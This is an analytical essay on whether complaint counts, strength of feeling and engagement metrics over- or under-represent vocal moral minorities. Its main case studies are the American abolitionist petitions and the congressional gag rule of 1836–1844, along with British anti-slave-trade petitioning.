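# Do complaint counts and strength of feeling amplify or drown out vocal moral minorities?

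## What feedback channels measure

Early American abolitionists were a vocal minority, and their opponents were vocal too. In May 1836 the US House of Representatives responded to antislavery petitions with a gag rule that set them aside unread. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Gag Rule in Congress* recounts how former president John Quincy Adams led an eight-year struggle against the rule.

A feedback channel is any arrangement by which people's reactions reach a decision-maker or a ranking or training system. Examples include a legislature that takes in petitions, a city complaint line, and the ratings that companies use to train chatbots. A vocal moral minority is a small group that persistently presses a moral claim against prevailing opinion, as the abolitionists did. The term applies equally to groups with good causes and terrible ones. Whether a channel amplifies such a group or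 drowns it out depends heavily on what the channel counts, and the different things it might count are easy to confuse.

### People, feelings and messages

*Headcount* is the number of people on each side, counting each person once. *Preference intensity* is how much a person cares which outcome happens. In *Who cares?*, Cavaillé, Chen and Van der Straeten (2024) give each person a number between −1 and 1 for a proposed reform. The sign shows which side the person is on, and the distance from zero is the intensity. People whose numbers are closer to either end are more likely to do something about the issue that takes time or effort, such as turning out to protest. Nobody can observe this number directly. Surveys can ask people how strongly they feel, but a strong answer takes no effort, and some respondents tick the strongest box only because their party expects it.

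*Complaint volume* is the number of messages that a channel receives. It is a product:

complaint volume = people who hold the view × share of them who speak × messages per speaker

Someone who sees only the total number of letters cannot tell how many people they represent. Fifteen letters could come from fifteen people who each wrote once, from one person who wrote fifteen times, or from 1,500 people of whom one in a hundred bothered to write.

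Complaint totals can mislead even when the complaints aren't about morals. New York's 311 system, through which residents report problems such as damaged street trees, receives over 3 million reports a year. A neighbourhood with few reports may have few damaged trees, or it may have residents who don't report them. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, used duplicate reports to separate the two. The first report about a tree establishes that the problem exists, and the pace of further reports about the same tree shows how readily people there report. Some neighbourhoods reported three times as quickly as others. In New York, reporting was faster where residents were richer, whiter and more educated. Anonymised caller details from the parks department also let the researchers remove repeat reports by the same person,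 which the public data does not allow.

Heating complaints follow a similar pattern. *Equity in 311 Reporting* (2017) compares buildings in similar physical condition and identifies neighbourhoods that under-used the line, or never used it, even when their buildings had heat and hot water problems. Neighbourhoods that over-reported had higher rents and incomes. A lack of complaints is therefore poor evidence that residents are content. The slant extends well beyond city services. The Social Science Research Council charts half a century of surveys in which affluent and well-educated Americans are consistently over-represented in political activity other than voting.

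People who feel strongly are more likely to speak up, but this link can be much stronger on one side of a dispute than on the other. American opinion on gun permits is a clear example. *The Gun Control Paradox*, published in the sociology magazine Contexts, reported a 2011 survey in which 57% of respondents favoured requiring a police permit to buy a gun and 43% opposed it. Supporters also said they felt more strongly. Yet 13% of opponents had both written to an official and given money to an organisation concerned with the issue, compared with 3% of supporters. In every 100 respondents, about 5.6 opponents and 1.7 supporters had done both, a ratio of more than three to one.

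Schuman and Presser (1981), in *Attitude-action Connection and the Issue of Gun Control*, had found the same pattern three decades earlier. Among people who thought the issue most important, opponents of permits tended to act and supporters did not, which the two researchers tentatively attributed to opponents' better organisation. The later survey is consistent with that explanation, since 34% of the opponents who had both written and given money belonged to the National Rifle Association, against 4% of the other opponents. But people who are going to act anyway may also be the ones who join, so the figures don't prove that organisation caused the difference. A legislator who judged strength of feeling by the mail would have concluded that opponents felt more strongly than supporters, when the reverse was true.

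*Engagement* is recorded behaviour such as clicks, replies, shares and viewing time, whether approving or hostile. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) includes both upvotes and downvotes in its definition. A plain count of engagement therefore doesn't distinguish approval from hostility. If five admirers share an abolitionist pamphlet online and fifteen enemies reply in fury, the pamphlet has twenty engagements. Cunningham and colleagues also point out that a small fraction of users commonly accounts for most engagement, which makes it as uneven as complaint volume. A platform can avoid some of these problems by showing a survey question to a random sample of users, but this yields far less data.

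### Amplified compared with what?

A group's *amplification ratio* is its share of the channel's signal divided by its share of the people. The channel amplifies the group if the ratio is above 1 and drowns it out if the ratio is below 1. In the gun survey, if the signal is the people who had both written and given money, the ratio is about 1.8 for opponents of permits and about 0.4 for supporters.

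The baseline matters because research on social media uses the same phrase for other comparisons. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (2021) compares a tweet's reach among users with a ranked feed to its reach among users with a reverse-chronological one, so 50% means that users with the ranked feed are 50% more likely to see it. *Auditing Political Exposure Bias* (2024) compares how often an account appears in the feeds of left- or right-leaning test accounts with how often it appears in those of politically balanced ones. Neither figure converts into a ratio based on population. A ranking algorithm can raise a politician's tweets well above their chronological reach while the politician's supporters still get less attention than is proportionate to their numbers.

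No baseline is neutral, either. The philosopher Lazar (2024) observes in *Communicative Justice and the Distribution of Attention* that even a village noticeboard amplifies whoever pins something to it, compared with having no board. Population share is a useful baseline for judging whether a few people sound like many, but that doesn't mean every group ought to have a ratio of 1.

### Being noticed and prevailing

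A group can supply a large share of the feedback and still lose. Lazar separates expression, which is producing something meaningful, from attention, which is another person's mind turning towards it. A decision is a further step. The gag rule, reproduced in DocsTeach's *The "Gag Rule" Resolution*, blocked attention by ordering that antislavery petitions lie on the table "without being debated, printed, read or referred". The House rescinded the rule in 1844, after Adams had argued that stifling petitions was unconstitutional whatever one thought of slavery. The repeal gained the petitioners a hearing but did not end slavery.

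A visible minority can gain influence when the decision-maker has something to lose. Hill (2022) argues that candidates sometimes side with an intense minority against a milder majority because they can be more certain of winning the votes of people who care a great deal. In Hill's account, people show their intensity by volunteering, giving money and speaking out. These signals are reliable only to the extent that people who feel strongly also act, which was true of only one side in the gun case.

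### An invented population

The choice of measure can make a large difference, as an invented example shows. Suppose 100 people all have access to a feedback channel, and strength of feeling is scored by number. Five people want a reform at strength 10, fifteen oppose it at strength 8, and the other 80 oppose it at strength 1. Only people above strength 5 complain.

| What the channel counts | For reform | Against | Reformers' ratio | Defenders' ratio | Mild opponents' ratio |
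|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Headcount | 5 | 95 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Summed intensity | 50 | 200 | 4 | 3.2 | 0.4 |
| Complaints, one per complainer | 5 | 15 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
| Complaints, ten per reformer | 50 | 15 | 15.4 | 1.5 | 0 |

If each member of the two vocal groups complains once, the reformers are 5% of the people and send 5 of the 20 complaints, or 25%, a ratio of 5. The defenders are 15% of the people and send 75% of the complaints, which is also a ratio of 5. The channel therefore amplifies both groups equally, while the mild majority sends nothing. An official reading the file would see a dispute between two camps and no sign that the other 80 people mildly oppose the reform. The reformers are far more visible than in a vote, but the defenders' complaints still outnumber theirs three to one.

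If each reformer who complains does so ten times, the count becomes 50 to 15 and reform is ahead, although nobody has changed their mind or cares more than before. The defenders are now behind even though the channel still over-represents them, since their ratio is still above 1. Counting one complaint per person would put the defenders back ahead, but the count would still not reflect the 80.

Summing intensity does include them, at a weight of 1 each, and the reformers lose again. Giving strong feeling too little weight is not the problem, since the reformers still lose if the designers square every strength before adding, or even raise it to the fourth power. At the fourth power they lose by 50,000 to 61,520, because the 15 defenders are nearly as intense and three times as numerous. Reform edges ahead only at the fifth power.

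### People without access

Now suppose the decision also affects 20 people who cannot use the channel, each of whom wants reform at strength 50. Reform still loses on headcount, 25 to 95, but its summed intensity rises from 50 to 1,050, against 200 for the other side. Even if the channel counted only complaints, one from each of these 20 people would put reform ahead 25 to 15, instead of behind 5 to 15.

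Who has access can therefore matter more than how the channel weights feeling. Hardly any plausible weighting let the reformers win among the original 100, but they win under the simplest weighting once the missing 20 are admitted. This holds even if the newcomers' strength of feeling is far below 50, as long as it is above 7.5 each, which is less than the defenders' own strength. Under a headcount, however, more than 90 newcomers would have to join before reform had the larger side.

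Such people are an *excluded party*. The enslaved are the obvious example. John M. Patton of Virginia held, in the words of an 1837 resolution quoted in NewseumED's *Virginia Rep. John M. Patton*, that no petition from slaves could come before the House without "endangering the integrity of the Union". Adams believed that everyone, slave or free, had the right to petition, according to the National Archives' *Resolution by Representative John Quincy Adams holding the gag rule unconstitutional*. An analyst who calculates amplification ratios over the 100 people with access will not detect the exclusion of the other 20, because they are absent from both the signal and the population.

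Baum (2020), in *Social Choice Ethics in Artificial Intelligence*, divides the design of any such procedure into standing (whose views are included), measurement (how designers find out those views) and aggregation (how they combine them). He argues that designers have to settle standing at the outset, since a procedure cannot choose its own first members. Women in the United States, for instance, first got the vote when men voted to give it to them. His examples of parties with no say include future generations and animals. He also imagines a self-driving car that learns its driving style from its passengers, which leaves out everyone else affected by its pollution. *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback* (2024) warns more generally that ad hoc ways of handling human feedback to AI could marginalise significant groups. Including an excluded party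 would not always help a reform, because that party might oppose it or be divided.

### Whether one person's 10 is another person's 10

The summed figures all assume that strengths of feeling can be compared between people, which many economists have denied. Kenneth Arrow, a founder of modern social choice theory, wrote that "interpersonal comparison of utilities has no meaning", a line quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory*. Adding up gains and losses requires a common unit, so that a gain of one point means the same for everybody. It does not require a common zero point or knowing who is happier overall, because only differences between outcomes enter the sum. Without a common unit, someone could multiply only the reformers' strengths by five, and reform would win among the original 100 by 250 to 200.

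Measurement doesn't remove the difficulty, because two people may both call an issue "extremely important" and mean different things by it. Cavaillé and colleagues give this caution about their own survey tools. Philosophers still argue about how much depends on comparisons between people. *Interpersonal Comparisons of What?* (2023) accepts that, on a narrow reading, social choice can do without comparing people's welfare, but defends a broader version of the claim that these comparisons are necessary.

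Headcount only partly avoids these problems, even though it uses only which side each person is on. If the aim is the greatest total benefit, majority rule achieves it when everyone has the same amount at stake. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a result by Brighouse and Fleurbaey that, when stakes differ, the best rule weights each vote in proportion to the voter's stake. Defending headcount on those grounds therefore assumes that people's stakes are equal, which is itself a comparison between people. Other defences, such as that headcount treats every voter alike, do not need this assumption. Whether strong feeling deserves extra moral weight is a separate question.

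Rough comparisons may be enough in some cases. In the invented population, the 20 excluded people tip the sum towards reform unless their strength of 50 overstates how much they care, relative to everyone else, by more than a factor of six.

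## Antislavery petitions and anti-abolition protest in the United States, 1833–1844

### The size of the movement

Opponents of slavery founded the American Anti-Slavery Society in 1833 to campaign for immediate abolition. Jenkins and Stewart (2003) report in *The Gag Rule, Congressional Politics, and the Growth of Anti-Slavery Popular Politics* that it had 1,350 local chapters by 1838. Its membership is much less certain. The reference publisher EBSCO reports that the society claimed 250,000 members that year, but the state returns that Jenkins and Stewart reprint from the society's annual report add up to only about 73,000. Jenkins and Stewart think this total is very likely too low.

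The claim of 250,000 members is still hard to believe. The Liberator Files' *1006 Anti-Slavery Societies nationally* reprints an 1837 article in which the abolitionist newspaper The Liberator added up the membership of the 607 societies that had reported it. They averaged about 92 members each. At that size, 1,350 societies would have had about 124,000 members, about half the number claimed. Jenkins and Stewart also give a total of 200,000 for 1840, when there were over 2,000 chapters. It would be odd for the society to have gained 650 chapters while losing 50,000 members.

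The United States had about 17 million people in 1840, nearly 2.5 million of them enslaved. Society members therefore made up between 0.4% and 1.5% of the population. Almost all lived in the 13 free states, which had about 9.7 million people, but they were spread very unevenly. More than 2% of people in Vermont and Massachusetts were members, while Indiana reported only 84 members. Many northerners disliked slavery but did not join a society, so membership figures count only committed abolitionists.

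### The postal campaign and the crowds

In the summer of 1835 the society mailed antislavery literature to white southerners, hoping to persuade them on religious and moral grounds. Southern leaders took the mailings as a call for slave revolt. On the night of 29 July, men broke into the Charleston post office and stole the papers. The next night a crowd of about 3,000 watched the papers burn, along with effigies of leading abolitionists.

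The city's postmaster asked Amos Kendall, the Postmaster General, what to do with further mailings. Kendall replied that he had no legal power to ban them but would not order anyone to deliver them. Southern postmasters then confiscated and destroyed antislavery mail under his guidance, as Jenkins and Stewart recount. Several southern communities offered $50,000 for Arthur Tappan, dead or alive. Tappan was a New York merchant who financed much of the society's work.

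Opponents also organised openly. Southern towns held public meetings that demanded laws against antislavery societies and publications in the North. Prominent citizens condemned the abolitionists at meetings in northern cities, including one in Boston's Faneuil Hall in August 1835. Most northerners would not go as far as the South wanted. In Jenkins and Stewart's account, northerners generally cared little about the liberties of Black people but strongly supported free speech and assembly for white people. That distinction mattered once the dispute moved to Congress.

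On 21 October 1835 a large crowd in Boston broke up a meeting of the city's Female Anti-Slavery Society. The crowd had come for George Thompson, a British abolitionist lecturer, but he was not there, so they seized William Lloyd Garrison, the editor of The Liberator. They dragged him through the streets with a rope around him until the mayor put him in jail for his safety. On the same day a crowd in Utica, New York, drove out a convention that had met to form a state antislavery society. In 1837 a mob in Alton, Illinois, killed the newspaper editor Elijah Lovejoy as he defended his printing press.

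Shmoop's study guide *Abolitionists Statistics* reports 165 incidents of anti-abolitionist mob violence in northern cities between 1833 and 1838. Writers often credit this figure to the historian Leonard Richards, whose *"Gentlemen of Property and Standing"* (1970) is the best-known study of the northern mobs, but the attribution remains unconfirmed. The figure counts incidents regardless of size, so three thousand people around a bonfire would count once, as would a dozen men throwing eggs at a lecturer. An average crowd of 500, which is purely an assumption, would mean about 80,000 participants, more than the society's reported membership. An average of 50 would mean about 8,000.

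Richards found that many members of these mobs were lawyers, merchants and other established men, who could reach a congressman without sending him a petition. Abolitionists mostly had fewer ways to reach one, and half of the people they eventually recruited to sign petitions could not vote.

### How a petition drive worked

By late 1835 the society's leaders had given up on persuading southern readers and turned to Congress. British abolitionists had already shown that mass petitioning was possible. The American petitions usually asked for less than national abolition. Many focused on the District of Columbia, because the Constitution explicitly gave Congress the power to legislate there. Others opposed the interstate slave trade, slavery in the territories or the annexation of Texas, which would have added slave states.

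At first, local societies circulated printed petitions, about a page long, arguing that slavery was sinful. Those meant for women to sign often included an apology for intruding on politics. In *A Firebrand in Our Hands*, a chapter of her book *Signatures of Citizenship* (2003), the historian Susan Zaeske describes how this changed. In May 1837 the first national convention of antislavery women met in New York and set a target of a million signatures. Under its plan, state offices would appoint one woman in each county, who would appoint one in each town. In cities, canvassers would visit every house and offer a petition to every female over sixteen. The county coordinator would check the signatures before sending them on. When the men of the national society organised their own drive shortly afterwards, their plan was very similar.

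The petitions became much shorter, most of them no more than five lines. According to Zaeske, the gag rule still allowed a congressman to state a petition's title, so abolitionists wanted a request he could finish before his colleagues shouted him down. Short forms also let organisers print up to twelve different requests on one sheet. Volunteers cut up the sheet, pasted each request at the top of a separate piece of paper and asked people to sign as many as they were willing to. They were instructed to approach people who were not abolitionists too, and to have everyone sign in person because copied names might look forged.

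Deborah Weston, who canvassed for petitions in Massachusetts, calculated in 1840 that she was walking 21 miles a week. Carpenter and Moore (2014) quote her letter in *When Canvassers Became Activists*, alongside a statistical study of the petitions. They assembled 8,647 petitions on slavery that reached the House between 1833 and 1845, with an average of 100 signatures each and a maximum of 5,299. They compared petitions from the same town or county in the same two-year Congress, allowing for what each petition requested, to see whether it mattered who did the canvassing.

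Petitions that women circulated among women averaged 76 more names than other petitions, which averaged about 85. Much of the gap came from a few petitions with more than 1,000 names. Without those, the gap fell to 42 names, which is still about 50% more. Carpenter and Moore attribute the difference to women's persistence and skill at persuasion, which many had practised in churches and moral reform societies.

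The petitions rarely identify the canvasser, so Carpenter and Moore assumed that a woman had circulated any petition that only women signed, since men of the time thought it beneath them to collect women's signatures. This weakens the comparison, because part of the gap could come from women being more willing to sign, not from women being better canvassers. To support their view that women were better canvassers, Carpenter and Moore cite a study of Rhode Island in which female canvassers tripled the number of names that paid male agents had collected.

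If they are right, a petition total depends heavily on who collects the signatures. Two towns with identical opinions could send Congress very different numbers of names because one had better canvassers. In the formula for complaint volume, canvassing raises the share of sympathisers who speak, and a sheet with several requests raises the number of messages per speaker.

### What the published totals count

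Modern accounts give very different totals for these petitions, mostly because some count documents and others count names. The National Archives' *Struggles over Slavery* states that abolitionists sent more than 130,000 petitions in 1837–38 asking for abolition in the District of Columbia. That figure is almost certainly a count of names. Carpenter and Moore found 5,437 petitions on all slavery-related subjects for the whole of 1837–39, and the archivists they consulted believed that the collection was intact. And at 100 names each, 130,000 documents would have carried 13 million signatures, in a region with fewer than 10 million people.

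Abolitionists of the time used the word "petitions" just as loosely. The Liberator Files' *Number of Petitions to Congress* reproduces an April 1837 table in which The Liberator listed 108,990 "petitions" from the congressional session that had just ended, including 6,413 from Vermont. Those figures must also be counts of names.

Garrison gave a larger total in a letter of May 1838, summarised in Reading Garrison's Letters' *Abolitionist Numbers*. He counted 414,471 signatures sent to the House in the past year, 213,394 from men and 201,077 from women, and nearly as many sent to the Senate. Garrison described them all as concerning the District of Columbia, but his total would be easier to reconcile with the figure of 130,000 if it also included petitions about Texas, the gag rule and other matters. Zaeske's afterword, *We Can No Longer Be Neglected or Forgotten*, gives 201,130 women's signatures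 for 1837 and roughly as many men's, so she and Garrison probably relied on much the same tally.

Textbooks provide two more figures. Macmillan's *Evangelical Abolitionism* gives nearly 500,000 signatures for 1835–38, which is in the same range as the sum of the yearly figures. Macmillan's *MAP 11.4 Women and Antislavery, 1837–1838* gives 67,000, which is much harder to reconcile with the other counts. It is less than a sixth of Garrison's total, and the map attributes two-thirds of the signatures to women, compared with just under half in Garrison's count. The map may cover only some of the petitions, but it is unclear which ones.

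Even contemporary counts disagreed. For the 1835–36 session, a House committee unsympathetic to the petitioners reported 176 petitions with about 34,000 signatures, while the Massachusetts Anti-Slavery Society reported at least 500 petitions with 75,000 to 100,000 signatures. Carpenter and Moore's collection holds only 159 petitions for the four years from 1833 to 1837, fewer than the committee counted in that one session. Some early petitions must therefore be missing, despite what the archivists believed, and the surviving documents exaggerate how suddenly petitioning grew.

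The next table compares several counts with the population of the free states. The percentages for signatures assume that every signature came from a different person, although some people certainly signed more than once.

| What someone might count | Number | Share of free-state population |
|---|---|---|
| Surviving petitions to the House, 1837–39 | 5,437 | not applicable |
| Signatures sent to the House, 1837–38 | 414,471 | 4.3% |
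| Signatures on the District of Columbia question, 1837–38 | about 130,000 | 1.3% |
| Reported society members, 1838 | about 73,000 | 0.8% |
| Claimed society members, 1838 | 250,000 | 2.6% |

About half of the population was under eighteen, so the shares of adults would be roughly double. Including the Senate petitions would raise the number of signatures to around 800,000 but would not add many people. The District of Columbia figure is probably the closest to a count of individuals, because a person had little reason to send the House two petitions for the same thing in the same year. It leaves out people who signed only petitions against annexing Texas or against the gag rule. According to the U.S. Capitol Visitor Center, Congress began referring to the petitions by weight.

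Contemporaries disputed whether all signatures deserved equal attention. Zaeske's *Discreditable to the National Character* recounts that in June 1838 Benjamin Howard of Maryland, who chaired the House Committee on Foreign Affairs, expressed "regret" that so many of the petitions about Texas came from women. Women could not vote, so a congressman who cared only about re-election could have halved Garrison's total when judging the risk to his seat.

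### The gag rule, 1836 to 1844

The House had long dealt with awkward petitions by sending them to a committee, printing them and then ignoring them. In December 1835 James Henry Hammond of South Carolina demanded that it refuse even to receive antislavery petitions, which he attributed to "ignorant fanatics". Months of argument followed. The House called on the states for petitions from north to south, so a fight over a New England petition kept southern members from presenting their own constituents' requests.

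The argument ended with a compromise resolution. Members could still present the petitions, but the House would then set them aside. The committee behind the resolution hoped to restore "tranquility to the public mind". Jenkins and Stewart stress a more practical motive. Martin Van Buren, soon to be president, needed to keep slavery off the agenda to hold northern and southern Democrats together in one party.

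| Date | What the House decided | Vote | Northern Democrats for the gag |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 1836 | Table slavery petitions automatically | 117–68 | 82% |
| January 1837 | Renew the rule | 129–69 | 90% |
| December 1837 | Renew it and extend it to the territories | 122–74 | 76% |
| December 1838 | Renew it on grounds of states' rights | 128–78 | 81% |
| January 1840 | Refuse to receive the petitions at all | 114–108 | 51% |
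| December 1844 | Repeal the rule | 108–80 | 35% |

The rule of 1840 gave the hardliners what Hammond had wanted, and unlike the earlier resolutions it became a standing rule of the House. But they lost about 20 votes over it, and from then on their majority was so thin that a small change in membership could undo it. Adams repeatedly moved for repeal and briefly succeeded in June 1841, before the House reversed itself.

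The House finally repealed the rule because its membership had changed; few members had changed their minds. Three-quarters of the members elected in 1842–43 were new. In the final vote, new northern Democrats favoured repeal by 51 to 21, while returning northern Democrats voted 8 to 4 to keep the rule. The newcomers had slightly more antislavery societies in their districts, and more of them had faced a candidate from the Liberty Party, which abolitionists had founded in 1840. The party rarely won more than 5% of the vote, but in 15 northern races it won more votes than the margin between the Whig and the Democrat.

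This is the kind of influence Hill described, but Jenkins and Stewart are cautious about how much of the change to attribute to it. Too few members switched their votes to test the explanation statistically, and the districts of new and returning members differed only modestly. In a later article, *Causal inference and American political development* (2019), they conclude more firmly that northern Democrats yielded to electoral pressure.

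### Why closing the channel produced more petitions

The gag rule's supporters expected the petitions to stop, but the number of signatures rose from about 109,000 in the 1836–37 session to over 414,000 the following year, if The Liberator's and Garrison's tallies are comparable. An obvious reason is that the rule gave abolitionists a second, much more popular cause. Northerners who thought Congress should listen to its citizens could sign against the gag rule without accepting any of the abolitionists' case against slavery.

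Abolitionists saw this immediately, and in July 1836 the American Anti-Slavery Society published an appeal to Americans who disliked abolitionism but valued the First Amendment, warning that their own liberties would be next. The National Archives' *Petition of Amos A. Phelps and 31 others, citizens of Boston, Mass* explains that the rule also seemed to confirm abolitionists' claims that a southern "Slave Power" threatened everyone's freedom. Women had a further grievance, because petitioning was one of the few political acts open to them.

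In an 1840 letter, Deborah Weston reported that she could get only 25 names for one women's petition. But she had already collected 82 for the women's petition against the gag rule, and the men's version had about 250, with "scarcely anyone refusing". Her experience may not have been typical. In Carpenter and Moore's data, petitions that mentioned the gag rule had about 13 fewer names on average than others from the same places. They still made up 21% of the collection, and women's canvassing was associated with larger gains in counties where more of the petitions attacked the rule.

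The rule was probably not the only cause of the increase. The women's convention, the new short forms and the threat of Texas joining the Union all came in 1837. That year Sarah and Angelina Grimké, sisters from a South Carolina slaveholding family, also toured New England, speaking against slavery in churches and urging women to canvass. Some of these developments were reactions to the rule, so its separate effect is very hard to estimate.

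The effect also did not last. The House files contain 5,437 petitions from the Congress of 1837–39, then 1,601, 809 and 665 from the next three. Carpenter and Moore, in *Appendix for When Canvassers Became Activists*, connect the decline after 1840 with a split in the antislavery movement over the role of women. Fewer people may also have bothered to petition once the House refused even to receive the petitions. By then resistance to the rule had spread well beyond petitioners. The dissertation *Meaning of the right of petition* describes how outrage grew in the northern press and northern Democrats' position quickly became untenable.

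Counting the new allies' signatures as support for abolition would have overestimated the movement, perhaps by a lot. A person who signed only against the gag rule was defending the right to petition. Adams himself was never an abolitionist, according to the First Amendment Encyclopedia, though he opposed the spread of slavery to the territories.

### The petition from twenty-two enslaved people

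On 6 February 1837 Adams told the Speaker, James K. Polk, that he had a petition from twenty-two people who said they were slaves, and asked whether he could present it. Polk referred the question to the House. Members shouted for Adams's expulsion. One said that the House should burn any petition in which slaves asked for their freedom, and Waddy Thompson of South Carolina moved to censure Adams for "gross disrespect".

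Adams let this go on for some time before he revealed that the petitioners wanted Congress to preserve slavery. Zaeske thinks the petition probably came from slaveholders. The First Amendment Encyclopedia describes it as a request for emancipation, but Zaeske's version follows Adams's explanation during the debate and explains why the southern members felt that he had made fools of them.

The censure motion failed, but even after the revelation the House voted by wide margins that it could not receive the petition and that slaves had no right to petition at all. It therefore rejected a request that most southerners would have agreed with, because slaves appeared to be making it. The gag rule already kept out petitions about slavery, whoever sent them, and the new resolution also barred slaves from petitioning on any other subject.

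Adams warned that Congress could extend the same principle to others until petitioning belonged only to "the dominant party of the day". Antislavery women had reason to take this seriously because their own citizenship was in doubt. At their convention three months later, they resolved unanimously that the right to petition came from God and belonged to the slave as well as the free. White northerners generally, however, cared about their own right to petition, and the repeal of 1844 concerned petitions about slavery, not petitions from slaves.

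Some enslaved people petitioned state legislatures about their own cases. Sally Dabney of Richmond, whose free husband had left her all his property but had not explicitly freed her, asked the Virginia assembly in 1834 to recognise her freedom. Carpenter and Moore's appendix includes her petition among nearly 3,000 slavery-related petitions to southern legislatures between 1777 and 1867. Most were individual pleas, and no southern movement existed to combine them into a campaign.

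### Petitions, protests and heads

The petitions were a very poor guide to the balance of opinion on slavery, since the petitioners' opponents had little reason to petition a House that was already on their side. A congressman who judged by the petitions alone would have thought that almost everyone who cared about slavery opposed it. The 130,000 or so people who signed about the District of Columbia were under 1% of the population, yet nearly all the signatures were against slavery. On that basis their amplification ratio was over 100, far above any in the invented population. Counting sympathisers who had not signed as part of the group would lower the ratio, though not enough to make the petitions a good guide.

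The petitions were a better guide to where antislavery feeling was strong within the North. Signatures were concentrated in Massachusetts, western New York and a few other areas, much as the society's chapters were. The near absence of petitions from the South does not show a lack of antislavery feeling there, because antislavery activity was dangerous and the people with the most to complain about were enslaved.

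Counting protests would have given the opposite impression. Abolitionists held meetings and their opponents broke them up, so a list of violent incidents would have consisted largely of action against abolition. Congress would have learned from the list that many northerners were hostile to the movement, which the petitions did not show. But the list would have included only the angriest opponents, not the much larger number who didn't want trouble with the South. Burning mailbags and wrecking presses also reduced the number of people abolitionists could recruit, so the two sides' totals were not independent of each other, whereas they would have been if both sides had only written letters.

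A headcount of free people would have gone heavily against immediate abolition. No opinion polls exist for the period, but the antislavery Liberty Party won about 62,000 of 2.7 million votes, or 2%, in the 1844 presidential election. That share understates support for abolition, because women could not vote and some abolitionist men preferred a candidate who might win. Even so, actual support would have had to be many times higher to reach a majority.

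Including the enslaved would have narrowed the gap without closing it, since they were about 15% of the national population, though a majority in South Carolina and Mississippi. Adding up how much was at stake for each person could have changed the result. Even if every free American had opposed emancipation, which is implausible, the total would still have favoured it as long as freedom mattered about six times as much to the average enslaved person as keeping slavery did to the average free one.

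The Constitution added three-fifths of a state's enslaved population to its free population when allocating House seats. Adams pointed out in the debate of 1837 that this transferred enslaved people's representation to their masters. By a rough calculation from the 1830 census, this rule gave the slave states about 25 extra seats. In January 1840, the House voted by a margin of six votes to stop receiving antislavery petitions.

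## Petitions for and against the slave trade in Britain, 1788–1833

American abolitionists took up mass petitioning because they had seen it work, slowly, in Britain. In May 1787 a committee of twelve men, nine of them Quakers, met in London to campaign against the slave trade, the shipping of captive Africans to the Americas. They did not ask Parliament to free people already enslaved. Within five years petitions for their cause far outnumbered those against it, but Parliament took another 15 years to end the trade and 26 more to end slavery in the Caribbean colonies.

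### The size of the campaigns

Most of the petition counts below come from Jones (1998), *The mobilisation of public opinion against the slave trade and slavery*. The signature totals for 1788 and 1833 are historians' usual estimates, and the percentages are rough.

| Year | Petitions against the trade or slavery | Signatures | Share of British population |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1788 | just over 100 | 60,000–100,000 | about 1% |
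| 1792 | 519 | 390,000–400,000 | 4% |
| 1814 | 861 | 755,000 | 6% |
| 1833 | 5,020 | over 1.3 million | 8% |

The 1792 figure of 390,000 names is an estimate based on the counts for only 44 petitions. It implies an average of around 750 names across all 519 petitions, which may be a little high because newspapers were more likely to report the count for a large town. Glasgow sent more than 13,000 names, while the whole county of Shropshire sent 464. *Popular politics and British anti-slavery* (Oldfield, 1998) puts the total at 400,000.

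Manchester petitioned first, in December 1787. According to Discovering Bristol's *Legislation in Parliament*, 10,639 people signed, more than a fifth of the town. Few women signed petitions in these years. If nearly all the signers were men, and adult men made up about 30% of the population, roughly two-thirds of the town's adult men signed.

The petitioners wanted different things. In 1788 those of Wakefield asked for regulation first and abolition "in due time", and London's Common Council asked only for an inquiry. Some people thought they were petitioning against slavery itself, until the committee advertised that it had no such plan. Choosing the smaller demand probably brought in more names. Anthis and Anthis (2017), in *Social Movement Lessons From the British Antislavery Movement*, recommend the same approach to campaigners against animal farming today.

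Drescher's *The Breakthrough 1787–92* quotes Stephen Fuller, Jamaica's lobbyist in London, conceding in 1788 that a vast majority of the British public was hostile to the slave interest. Fuller had no reason to flatter his opponents, although an alarming report might have encouraged his employers to spend more on lobbying. If three-quarters of the public did favour abolition, and sent nearly all the signatures, the abolitionists' amplification ratio was about 1.3, compared with over 100 for the American petitioners. British petitions were therefore a much better guide than American ones to which side had more supporters.

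### How organisers produced a petition

The London committee began with a list of about 130 correspondents across Britain, mostly friends and business contacts of its members. The list had one name in Scotland and three in Wales, and both countries sent few petitions in 1788. In early 1792 the committee sent William Dickson to tour Scotland, and Scottish towns, trades, universities and church bodies then petitioned in large numbers. Opinion may also have changed in those four years, but the low Scottish count in 1788 at least partly reflects how few contacts the committee had there.

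The committee prepared the 1792 campaign in secret. According to notes in Dickson's diary, supporters were to hand out a summary of the evidence against the trade without mentioning petitions, because people who knew they would be asked to sign "would not read at all". Secrecy also kept the planters and merchants from getting up counter-petitions in the same towns. Jones found that they presented none that year, so the abolitionists' enormous lead was partly the result of surprise.

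Routine clearances and the 1834 fire at the Palace of Westminster destroyed nearly all the petitions, so historians cannot study who signed them. Huzzey's *A Microhistory of British Anti-Slavery Petitioning* instead uses documents that survive in the port of Plymouth. Before a town petitioned, leading residents usually signed a requisition, a written request for the mayor to call a public meeting. Huzzey identified the 45 men who signed Plymouth's requisitions on slavery or the slave trade in 1814, 1826 and 1828, and traced their other activities through trade directories, election records and a diary.

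Organisers settled much of a public meeting's business before the public arrived. In 1825 John Prideaux, a Plymouth chemist, advised a solicitor in the next town to hold a private meeting first, where supporters could draft the requisition (the formal request for a public meeting) and the resolutions, and decide who would do what at the public meeting. The mayor who received the 1814 requisition, Henry Woollcombe, was a lawyer who had heard the abolitionist MP William Wilberforce speak in London the month before. Woollcombe's brother signed it, and Huzzey thinks the mayor probably encouraged the request he then granted.

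These men also organised many other things. Of the 34 who signed in 1826, 11 had signed a requisition for penal reform in 1819, and 11 signed one to relieve poverty in the north of England. Nine of the first 13 presidents of the local law society supported at least one of the slavery requisitions. People in a town with a library, a law society and several active congregations could produce a petition quickly on almost any subject, while villagers with the same opinions might send nothing.

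Even experienced organisers, however, evidently needed a public that was willing to sign. Woollcombe and Prideaux also supported political rights for Roman Catholics, which most of Plymouth opposed. In 1829 a petition in favour drew 50 signatures, while thousands of people signed against. We don't know how many people signed the town's antislavery petitions, because those petitions are among the ones that burned or were thrown away. Plymouth is also only one town, and Huzzey does not claim that it was typical.

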